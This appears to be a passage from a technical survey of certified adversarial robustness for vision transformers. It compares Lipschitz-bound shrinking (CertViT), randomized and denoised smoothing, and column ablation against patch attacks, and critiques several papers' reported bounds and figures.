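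The next step shrinks the weights of each layer separately. It records the layer's inputs and outputs on training images, then searches for the weight matrix that reproduces those outputs within a tolerance and has the smallest sum of absolute values. The search combines two operations. Shrinking moves every weight toward zero by an amount β and stops at zero, so with β = 0.1 a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. Projection finds the nearest matrix that meets the tolerance.

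Douglas–Rachford splitting, a standard optimization method, alternates between these operations. With Z as a working copy of the weights and λ as a step size, each round computes

$$W = \text{shrink}(Z), \qquad V = \text{project}(2W - Z), \qquad Z_{\text{new}} = Z + \lambda(V - W).$$

Suppose a layer has a single weight that must stay between 2 and 3, with β = 1, λ = 1 and a starting value of 2.8. Shrinking gives W = 1.8, projection gives V = 2, and Z rises to 3. In the next round, shrinking gives W = 2, the smallest permitted value, and Z stops changing. The published algorithm has W − V instead of V − W in the last step. With that sign, W would go from 1.8 to 1.6 to 1.2 and never return to the permitted range, so this is presumably a misprint.

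After five to seven passes of this procedure, Gupta and Verma fine-tune the whole network to recover lost accuracy. They describe nothing that would keep the bound from growing during this stage. The shrinking step also doesn't directly target the spectral norm, which the bound depends on. A 100 × 100 identity matrix and a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 100 have the same sum of absolute entries, but their spectral norms are 1 and 100.

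For the smaller benchmarks, they trained their own transformers with L2 attention, then applied the method. The radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the others. Accuracies are in percent, and the attack is PGD.

| Benchmark | Bound before | Bound after | Clean before | Clean after | Attacked after | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 64.2 | 54.5 |
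| CIFAR-10 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.1 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 42.7 | 33.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 12.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 21.6 | 9.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 13.2 | 42.4 | 36.3 | 13.1 | 2.3 |

On ImageNet, only the two smallest of the fourteen models received any certificates. ViT-Tiny with 16-pixel patches certified 21.7% at 36/255, with a bound of 10.9 and a clean accuracy of 57.9%. DeiT-Tiny, a model of the same size trained with a different recipe, certified 17.3%. The bounds for the other twelve ranged from 73 for ViT-Small to 41 billion for the largest Swin Transformer, and even a bound of 73 requires a margin of 14.6 to certify an image at this radius. Gupta and Verma attribute the failures to a loose bound that grows with depth and size.

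### Doubts about the reported bounds

Even the successful certificates may not be proofs. Gupta and Verma take their attention bound from Kim and colleagues but give no explicit formula for it. That bound grows with the number of tokens, so the bound of any network built from such layers should grow too. The three ViT-Base models in the ImageNet experiments can be used to test this, because they have the same layers but use different patch sizes and therefore different numbers of tokens. The last column of the table below gives Kim and colleagues' bound for one head with weight matrices of norm 1.

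| Model | Patches per image | Network bound before shrinking | Network bound after | Attention bound per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 8-pixel patches | 784 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 785 | 62.6 |
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 196 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1,720 | 23.7 |
| ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | 49 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 8,792 | 8.3 |

If the two networks' attention matrices have equal norms of 1 or more, the difference between 62.6 and 8.3 over 12 layers should make the first network's bound at least ten billion times the third's. Instead, the first network's reported bound is half the third's before shrinking and one-eleventh of it afterward. The models' different weights could explain this only if they cancelled a factor of ten billion almost exactly. Of the two ViT-Small models, the one with more patches also has the smaller bound. The calculation therefore probably left out the number of tokens.

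For the CIFAR-10 network, which has 64 patches and six layers, the missing factor could be as large as 10.2 per layer. A certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of 1.8 when the bound is 9.1. If the correct bound were only ten times larger, the required margin would be 18, and few or none of the 33.1% would still be certified.

Layer normalization raises a similar problem. Gupta and Verma list fully connected, convolutional and attention layers as the parts of a transformer and never mention normalization, although they started from a standard implementation that includes it. If the layer normalizations stayed in place, a valid bound has to cover them, and each can multiply small differences by up to 1,000. Gupta and Verma also make a smaller error by rounding the steepest slope of the GELU activation down from 1.129 to 1.12, which makes the bound for six layers about 5% too small.

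None of this shows that the networks are fragile at 36/255. Accuracy under PGD attack is above certified accuracy in every case, as it would be if the certificates were correct. But PGD is a fairly weak attack, so this result can't replace a valid bound.

The comparisons with earlier methods also need correction. Gupta and Verma applied CertViT to a convolutional network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers and certified 57.3% of CIFAR-10. They put GloRo at 49.3% in their own run and Local-Lip at 54.1%. Menon and colleagues list higher figures than CertViT's for both, 60.0% for GloRo with the same architecture and 60.7% for Local-Lip. They also criticize CertViT for needing several iterations and for scaling poorly to harder datasets.

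Their table also overstates CertViT's parameter counts tenfold, listing its transformers at 41, 49 and 91 million where Gupta and Verma report 4.1, 4.9 and 9.1 million. LipShiFT, with 49 million, is therefore more than five times as large as the CertViT network it beat on Tiny ImageNet, rather than about half as large, as the table implies.

The experiments in *CertViT* are also harder to repeat because the paper gives conflicting settings. The main text sets β to 0.01 and the tolerance to 0.1, while the appendix lists a tolerance of 0.01 for every transformer and values of β from 0.1 to 0.25. With the appendix's values, each round shrinks the weights 10 to 25 times as much.

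### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing doesn't require bounds on the network's layers. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every color value, classifies the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The method works with any network because the proof uses only the noise and the resulting labels. The guarantee applies to the most common label, but not to the network's label for the original image.

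Suppose the winning class would get a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for every change with an l2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

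The formula follows from how an attack shifts the noise cloud. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if r is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the network outputs the winner on one side of a flat boundary and the runner-up on the other, and the attacker moves the image perpendicular to the boundary, toward the runner-up's side. The winner's share then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With only two classes, this limit on r is the formula above.

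For σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. For shares of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.13, slightly less than 36/255. More noise increases the radius if the shares stay the same, but it makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p_A.

No one can compute the shares exactly for a large network, so the certificate is based on a sample. A common procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 10,000 or 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on that label's share that holds with 99.9% confidence. The next table shows how sampling limits the certificate even when every copy gets the same label.

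| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the winner's share | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A hundred noisy copies of an easy image are enough to certify a small radius, but each further tenfold increase in copies adds less to the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how the radius depends on the number of copies for models that take images and produce text, for which the usual tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input are impractical.

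### Denoising first

An ordinary pretrained classifier performs badly under this much noise because it was not trained on such images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solved this by placing a separately trained denoiser in front of the classifier. The voting and certification procedures stay the same, since the denoiser and classifier together act as a single classifier of noisy images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they learn to denoise at every noise level. At step t, such a model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. Carlini and colleagues therefore choose the step at which

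$$\frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2,$$

multiply the noisy image by √α_t, and ask the model for its estimate of the clean image.

They take this estimate in a single step. The usual procedure takes many small steps and adds fresh noise at each one. It gives sharper images, but it also adds details that weren't in the original, and classifiers do worse on these images than on the blurry but more faithful one-step estimate. Randomness seems to be part of the problem, because a deterministic sampler with 18 steps beat the one-step estimate. With σ = 1, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it needed 35 times as many diffusion-model evaluations.

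For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a denoiser, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, with BEiT-Large, a pretrained vision transformer with 305 million, without changing either model's weights. The system certified 71.1% of 1,000 test images at an l2 radius of 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method. It certified 54.3% at radius 1, 29.5% at 2 and 13.1% at 3. The result at radius 3 was below the best earlier one, and they suspect that the denoiser turns very noisy images into pictures of something else.

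These radii are much larger than 36/255, but an ImageNet image has 150,528 color values. If all of them change equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps.

The certificates depend heavily on the quality of the pretrained classifier. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues compared a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. "Tuned" means they trained the classifier further on denoised images. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

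| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Transformer | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Convolutional, tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Transformer, tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without tuning, the transformer has higher certified accuracy at every radius because it is more robust to the artifacts in denoised images. After tuning, the convolutional network is slightly more accurate at the two larger radii, although it has less than half as many parameters and was trained without extra data. These results don't suggest that attention makes smoothing harder.

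### Teaching the classifier about denoised images

Tuning on every denoised image can teach the classifier mistakes. For example, the denoiser may turn a dog into something that looks like a cat, which the classifier is then trained to call a dog. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the classifier to select the training images. It makes several denoised copies of each original and keeps only those that the classifier still assigns to the correct class. If there are none, which sometimes happens at the start, it keeps the copy with the highest score for that class. It repeats the selection at every training step because the classifier gets better at recognizing denoised images.

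A second loss trains the classifier on adversarially perturbed versions of the denoised copies, but only for original images whose copies were all recognizable. On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues update about 1% of the classifier's parameters through LoRA, which keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. They reach 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues.

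Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look for the most damaging noise instead of avoiding damaged images. The denoised image equals the original plus a multiple of the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. They draw random noise, adjust it by a gradient step to make the denoised image harder to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on that image. With BEiT-v2, a transformer with 87 million parameters, they certified 74% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 64% at 1, 40% at 2 and 29% at 3. At the same radii, the untuned classifier reached 62%, 54%, 30% and 13%, and tuning on random noise gave 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%.

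The 74% is the highest figure at radius 0.5 among these methods, but it comes from only 100 test images. Its sampling error is about nine points in either direction, which is too large to establish an improvement over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The gain at radius 3, from 13% to 29%, is more convincing.

### Doing without the denoiser

The denoiser accounts for much of the computation, since it is larger than the classifier and runs on every noisy copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one vision transformer to do the work of both denoiser and classifier. In pretraining, it receives the same image at two neighboring noise levels and learns to give both versions the same internal representation, different from those of other images. Matching neighboring levels links the noisiest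 version to the clean one through a chain of small steps. Lei and colleagues then train the network to classify images at one chosen noise level. A vision transformer trained only on this last stage learned poorly.

They also ran the method of Carlini and colleagues on their own hardware, with a classifier as large as their base model. The table compares ImageNet results, with certified accuracy in percent. A dash means there is no comparable timing.

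| Method | Test images | Noisy copies | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, BEiT-Large | 1,000 | 10,000 | – | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Same method, run by Lei and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | – | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| Lei and colleagues, base model | 500 | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6 | 45.2 | 27.0 |
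| Lei and colleagues, deeper model | 500 | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

The base model is nearly forty times as fast as the denoiser and classifier together, and somewhat more accurate. An older method that denoises in several steps and takes extra votes needed 52 minutes per image to reach 64.6% at radius 0.5. The first two rows differ by ten points at that radius, probably because BEiT-Large is the stronger classifier (88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 81.4%). Lei and colleagues' faster method requires its own pretraining run, so it doesn't certify a transformer that someone else has already trained.

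*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) adapts a pretrained ViT-Base directly to noisy images, either with LoRA or by learning a few extra input tokens, so it needs no denoiser. The LoRA matrices have rank 2, so adapting a 768 × 768 weight matrix requires training 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824.

The noise can also enter after the patch embedding, as in PixelDP, the defense based on differential privacy. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Gaussian noise worked there, but Laplace noise reduced accuracy to chance even at the lowest setting. This happened because the old rule for limiting the embedding's sensitivity adds up the absolute values of many weights and scales the sum down to 1, which shrank the signal to about 4% of the noise. Limiting the spectral norm instead left the signal at 2.4 times the noise, and training recovered.

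The original Laplace certificate didn't cover this repair. The obvious conversion between the two measures of sensitivity would have required about a hundred times as much noise, so the study adapts a known privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of values receiving noise. Even so, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation 1.47 times that of Gaussian noise for the same l2 guarantee, and adding Gaussian noise to the image itself gives a tighter certificate than PixelDP.

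*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce the sampling. It replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates how noise passes through it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies 84.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. These radii are l1 distances, the sum of the absolute changes. A change is never longer in l2 than in l1, so an l1 certificate is weaker than an l2 certificate at the same radius. A radius computed from a linearized network is also only an estimate unless it includes a limit on the linearization error.

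### Patch attacks and column ablation

An attacker with a sticker can completely change part of an image but not the rest. Lipschitz bounds and Gaussian noise help little against this attack, because replacing a 32 × 32 pixel square can move the image by an l2 distance of up to 55.

Derandomized smoothing is a defense for this case that votes over masked copies of the image. Each copy, called a column ablation, shows only a vertical band b pixels wide and hides everything else. An image w pixels wide has w such bands, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch m pixels wide touches at most m + b − 1 of them, and in the worst case it turns each of those votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leader is ahead by more than

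$$2(m + b - 1)$$

votes. For an ImageNet image with w = 224, b = 19 and m = 32, the patch can reach 50 bands, and the leader needs a lead of more than 100. A result of 165 votes to 59 is enough. The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty.

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues used vision transformers as the classifier in this scheme. A transformer treats an image as a set of tokens, so it can drop every token whose patch is completely hidden. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, and accuracy barely changes. With 16-pixel patches, a visible band 19 pixels wide usually touches two of the 14 columns of patches, leaving 28 of the 196 tokens. This reduces computation to a seventh in the feed-forward blocks and to a forty-ninth for comparing tokens in attention.

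A convolutional network also has to process the blank areas. It needs many layers to connect the top of the band with the bottom, while attention connects them in the first layer. Salman and colleagues trained both kinds of network on masked images and compared pairs of similar size. The table gives ImageNet results in percent for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, and the time for a batch of 1,024 images.

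| Classifier | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-Small | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-Base | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

The smaller transformer beats the larger convolutional network on every measure. The advantage is smaller on CIFAR-10, where ViT-Small has a certified accuracy of 63.8% against patches of 4 × 4 pixels and ResNet-50 has 59.0%.

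Wider bands of 37 pixels raised ViT-Base's clean accuracy to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy for 2% patches at 38.2%. Using only every tenth band cut the time to 3.2 seconds per batch, about the same as one ordinary pass of the large ResNet, with a certified accuracy of 36.9% for the same patch size.

The ability to choose which tokens to attend to is an advantage here, although it makes a small Lipschitz bound hard to prove. The proof uses only the vote counts and requires no analysis of the network's internals. But it gives no guarantee against faint changes spread over the whole image, because these reach every band.

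### Guarantee, cost and access

The methods differ in what they prove, and also in what someone needs in order to use them.

| Method | Guarantee | Work per image | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the bound (*CertViT*) | Certain if the bound is valid; l2 changes | One pass | All weights, training data |
| Smoothing with a ready-made denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence per image; l2 changes | At least 10,000 passes through two networks | Labels returned by the classifier |
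| Smoothing with a tuned classifier (Jang and colleagues) | 99.9% confidence per image; l2 changes | At least 10,000 passes through two networks | Weights for tuning, training data |
| Column ablation (Salman and colleagues) | Certain; patches up to a stated size | 224 passes over a few tokens each | Training on masked images |

A valid Lipschitz bound would be the most convenient of these methods to use. After one calculation for the whole network, it would give every prediction a certified radius with almost no further computation. LoFAST is also deterministic and takes a fraction of a second per image, but it requires a network built and trained for it.

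Smoothing requires the least access to the model. Someone who can only send images to a commercial model and read the labels can still certify the combined system if they can afford 10,000 queries per image. A confidence level of 99.9% means up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average, and lowering that rate requires more samples or smaller radii.

Smoothing achieves by far the highest certified accuracy for large pretrained transformers. Even if CertViT's bound were valid, its best ImageNet result, 21.7% at a radius of 0.141, would be far below the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues achieved with smoothing at a radius of 0.5.

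At deployment, the system must also take a majority vote over noisy copies of each input, because the certificate covers only the majority label. It can use fewer copies than certification does, and it abstains if the vote is too close to pass a statistical test. But even with 100 copies, each prediction takes 100 times as much computation as a single pass through the classifier, plus the computation for denoising.

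## Why certified transformers trail convolutional networks

Under randomized smoothing, transformers and convolutional networks get similar certificates, because the proof uses only the model's votes on noisy copies of the input. Transformers do worse when the certificate comes from a Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, the strongest convolutional network trained without extra images certifies 70.6% of test images, while a transformer with attention designed for certification certifies 56.6%.

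### The convolutional line

LiResNet, the network with linear residual blocks, set the standard in 2023 with 66.9%. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, extended it with dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. They keep the weights of these layers orthogonal with a Cholesky decomposition. Training adjusts a free square matrix V, and the layer computes

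$$VV^\top = CC^\top, \qquad W = C^{-1}V,$$

where C is triangular, with zeros above the diagonal. Then WWᵀ is the identity, so W preserves all distances. Triangular systems are quick to solve. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds with this method and 51.2 seconds with a matrix exponential, which was about as accurate.

Most of the improvement came from added capacity and better data. Hu and colleagues started from a LiResNet that reached 70.0% certified accuracy using generated images. Adding eight dense layers of 2,048 units raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, orthogonal weights added 2.2, and a better supply of generated images added 2.5, bringing it to 78.1%.

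BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, makes its convolutions orthogonal with a block reflector,

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

This matrix reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone, so it preserves lengths. Lai and colleagues also compared seven ways of controlling the convolutions, using the same overall design, loss and generated images. Certified accuracy ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, even though memory limits forced some versions to use fewer layers, so the choice of method matters little among convolutions with tight bounds.

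### The gap at 36/255

The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 only. OLSA is the attention layer with orthogonal matrices and a bounded softmax. An asterisk marks certificates whose calculation is doubtful, LipShiFT's because of the dropout factor and *CertViT*'s because its bound seems to leave out the number of tokens.

| Network | Mixing of patches | Parameters | Generated images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
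|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | Convolution | 49 million | No | 81.3 | 66.9 | 38.3 | 30.6 |
| Cholesky LiResNet | Convolution | 83 million | No | 81.0 | 69.8 | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| BRONet | Convolution | 68–75 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 40.2 | 29.0 |
| LipNeXt | Fixed shift | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 41.3 | 32.0 |
| LipShiFT | Fixed shift | 49 million | No | 71.8 | 63.2* | 34.1* | 28.1* |
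| Spatial MLP, linear blocks | Fixed matrix | Not given | No | – | 63.3 | 36.5 | – |
| OLSA transformer | Attention | Not given | No | – | 56.6 | 28.4 | – |
| CertViT | Attention | 4–9 million | No | 75.1 | 33.1* | 9.1* | 2.3* |
| LiResNet | Convolution | 49 million | Yes | 82.1 | 70.1 | 41.5 | 33.6 |
| Cholesky LiResNet | Convolution | 83 million | Yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 |
| BRONet | Convolution | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 49.1 | – |
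| LipShiFT | Fixed shift | 49 million | Yes | 73.6 | 65.2* | 35.8* | – |
| LipNeXt | Fixed shift | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 51.2 | – |

Menon and colleagues list the Cholesky LiResNet at 49 million parameters, but that is the size of the older LiResNet. The Cholesky version adds eight dense layers of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, or 34 million parameters, which brings the total to the 83 million that Lai and colleagues report. The Cholesky network scores 26.2% on Tiny ImageNet, below the older network's 30.6%, so that run may have been poorly tuned.

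In an ablation by Hu and colleagues, adding three generated images for every real one raised the Cholesky LiResNet's certified accuracy from 69.2% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.0% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100. The image generator was trained only on the benchmark's own training set, but Hu and colleagues discarded the worst fifth of its output using a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. That filter added about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Comparing the OLSA transformer with a network trained on generated images would mix up the effects of attention and data.

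As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. This fits the table if it refers to accuracy at the usual radii. Taken literally, it is slightly too strong, because the OLSA transformer certifies more than half of CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 36/255, close to the 60.0% of GloRo's convolutional network from 2021. The transformer results are easy to miss because they appear in an appendix to the LiResNet paper. The claim also applies only to Lipschitz-bounded networks, since smoothing has certified transformers at much larger radii.

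### A controlled comparison

The most useful evidence on the causes of the gap is in the appendix, where Hu and colleagues changed one part at a time in transformers with 12 layers and 256 channels. The next table compares the certified accuracy of these transformers, in percent at 36/255, with that of their convolutional networks of the same depth and width.

| Mixing of patches | Other block or residual branch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
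|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA attention | Ordinary feed-forward block | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| Spatial MLP | Ordinary feed-forward block | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| Spatial MLP | Linear residual block | 63.3 | 36.5 |
| Convolution | No residual connection | 59.2 | 35.0 |
| Convolution | Nonlinear residual branch | 60.0 | 33.5 |
| Convolution (LiResNet) | Linear residual branch | 66.3 | 37.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the transformers with LiResNet results of 66.9% and 38.3%, which they attribute to a 256-channel network. Their other tables show that these figures come from the 512-channel version. The 256-channel network scored 66.3% and 37.8%, so the gap is slightly smaller.

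The OLSA transformer trails LiResNet by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on CIFAR-100. Replacing attention with a spatial MLP, a constant matrix of mixing weights, recovers 6.0 and 5.3 points. Making the feed-forward block linear recovers another 0.7 and 2.8, and switching from there to a convolution recovers the remaining 3.0 and 1.3.

Replacing attention with a spatial MLP closes more than half of the gap, but it also removes a nonlinear residual branch from every layer. A spatial MLP is linear, so it merges with its shortcut into one matrix with an exact norm, while an attention layer needs the looser 1 + K rule. Among the convolutional networks, making the residual branch linear added 6.3 and 4.3 points, about as much as removing attention did. The shortcut around the attention layer might therefore contribute as much to the gap as attention itself.

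An easy control for this would be to add a nonlinearity to the spatial MLP's residual branch. The branch would then have the same kind of loose shortcut as attention, but its mixing weights still wouldn't depend on the image. If certified accuracy then fell to around 57%, the shortcut would be the main problem. It would also help to test the missing combination of OLSA with linear feed-forward blocks.

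The comparison is also limited because Hu and colleagues report neither parameter counts nor clean accuracy for the transformers. Using the same number of layers does not quite equalize depth, since a transformer layer contains two residual blocks and a LiResNet layer only one. Hu and colleagues say they found no Lipschitz attention competitive with LiResNet, but they report results only for OLSA.

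Model size probably doesn't explain much of the gap. A LiResNet with 12 blocks and 64 channels certifies 64.6% of CIFAR-10, eight points more than the OLSA transformer with four times as many channels. On CIFAR-100, the LiResNet certifies 36.5%, the same as the best of the transformers.

### Loose bounds do their damage in training

Hu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is loose bounds on attention, since exact norms are available for convolutions. Attacking the finished network can help check this. If attacks find few harmful changes but the certificate covers few images, the bound is probably too loose. The next table makes this comparison for CIFAR-10 at 36/255. SLL and CPL are older convolutional networks with residual layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction. "Small convolutional" is an eight-layer network with 2.4 million parameters that Gupta and Verma certified with the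 same method as their transformer.

| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Lost to the attack | Robust to the attack but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesky LiResNet, generated images | 87.0 | 82.3 | 78.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| SLL | 73.3 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| CPL | 78.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| LipShiFT | 71.8 | 65.0 | 63.2* | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| CertViT, small convolutional | 82.1 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 18.9 | 5.9 |
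| CertViT, transformer | 75.1 | 42.7 | 33.1* | 32.4 | 9.6 |

The two CertViT networks were attacked with PGD and the others with the stronger AutoAttack. CertViT's transformer has the largest uncertified share, 9.6 points, but this is a small part of its deficit. Even a perfect bound could not raise its certified accuracy above 42.7%, which is 35.4 points below the Cholesky LiResNet's. Most of the difference between these two networks is therefore a real difference in robustness.

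They also differ in size, data and loss function, so the two CertViT rows are a fairer comparison. In those rows, the transformer trails the convolutional network by 20.5 points in accuracy under attack and by 24.2 points in certified accuracy. The transformer's certificates may be invalid, and with a correct bound it might certify almost nothing. The uncertified share could then be as large as 42.7 points. But the 20.5-point gap under attack doesn't depend on any bound.

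These figures still understate the role of loose bounds, because a loose bound also changes what a network learns when the training loss includes it. Suppose the bound is s times the true Lipschitz constant L. To certify a radius r, the network needs a margin of

$$\sqrt{2}\,(sL)\,r = \sqrt{2}\,L\,(sr),$$

which with the exact constant would certify the radius sr. A network whose bound is three times too large therefore has to be stable out to 108/255 before it gets any credit at 36/255. BRONet certifies 70.6% at 36/255 but only 42.5% at 108/255, which gives a rough idea of how much harder that is.

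Hu and colleagues' results with convolutional networks suggest that this happens in practice. With 12 blocks, the conventional residual network, which has the looser bound, reached 74.0% clean accuracy and 60.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while LiResNet reached 80.4% and 66.3%. The looser bound apparently lowered both figures by about six points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. When a network is trained on its own bound, low clean accuracy can therefore be a sign that the bound is loose, even if accuracy under attack is close to certified accuracy.

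CertViT is an exception to this pattern. Its procedure shrinks the weights without a loss that encourages large margins. An attack at 36/255 causes it to misclassify images that it first classified correctly, and these images make up 32.4% of the whole test set. Its weak results reflect the lack of margin training more than the use of attention.

The same check would be informative for the OLSA transformer, but Hu and colleagues report only its certified accuracy. If its clean accuracy were close to LiResNet's 80.4%, that would seriously weaken the over-regularization explanation.

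### Weights that depend on the image

Even with an exact bound, attention would be at a disadvantage. A Lipschitz limit applies to the total change in the output, and in attention part of that change comes from changes in the mixing weights. In the earlier example with three scalar tokens, dot-product attention has a slope of 1 at a = 1, and two thirds of that slope comes from the change in the weights. A fixed average has a slope of only one third, so the network can amplify its output three times as much within the same limit.

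Attention can make up for this sensitivity only if its weights are better than those a fixed rule would give. This may be difficult on CIFAR images, which are only 32 pixels wide and usually show a single object. The controlled comparison is consistent with this explanation, but it can't distinguish real sensitivity from an overestimate, because replacing attention with fixed weights would raise certified accuracy in both cases.

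Smoothing results are some evidence that transformers are not generally worse at certification. Hu and colleagues compared the Cholesky LiResNet, a convolutional network, with the denoising method of Carlini and colleagues, whose best CIFAR-10 results at small radii come from a vision transformer. The smoothed system certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 and 35.5% at a radius of 1, compared with 52.2% and 35.1% for the convolutional network. The smoothed transformer had extra pretraining data, but a classifier that uses attention can clearly be part of a system with strong certificates.

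### Capacity under a Lipschitz limit

Lipschitz-bounded networks often underfit even their training images. Hu and colleagues note that LiResNet improves little beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and that at that size it still can't overfit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Lai and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of networks can fit random labels. For n training images x₁, …, xₙ and a loss whose slope is at most 1/τ, the complexity is at most

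$$\frac{L}{\tau n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i\|.$$

They also prove that the average margin loss on the training images can't fall below the probability of error minus twice the complexity, apart from a small sampling term. So when L is small, the network can't give every training image a large margin.

This formula does not depend on the architecture, so it also applies to convolutional networks. Limited capacity therefore explains the gap only if transformers lose more capacity than convolutional networks do, which a looser Lipschitz bound would cause. If the bound is three times too large, a network held to a bound of 1 has a true Lipschitz constant of only 1/3, and its complexity limit is a third as high.

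Some evidence suggests that certified accuracy depends on how capacity is added to a network. When Hu and colleagues added eight spatial MLP blocks after the last convolution of LiResNet, certified accuracy rose by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Adding eight dense layers before the classification head raised it by 3.4 and 2.1 points. Dense layers have millions of weights but add little computation. They tend to overfit in ordinary training, but the Lipschitz limit seems to prevent this.

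LipShiFT's results are harder to attribute to limited capacity. Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier on average, so the network wastes less capacity on unusual examples. If so, a network short of capacity should benefit a lot. But with three generated images for every real one, LipShiFT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only 2.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the Cholesky LiResNet at the same ratio. LipShiFT's training recipe differs from LiResNet's in many other ways, so something in it may have prevented the network from using the additional images.

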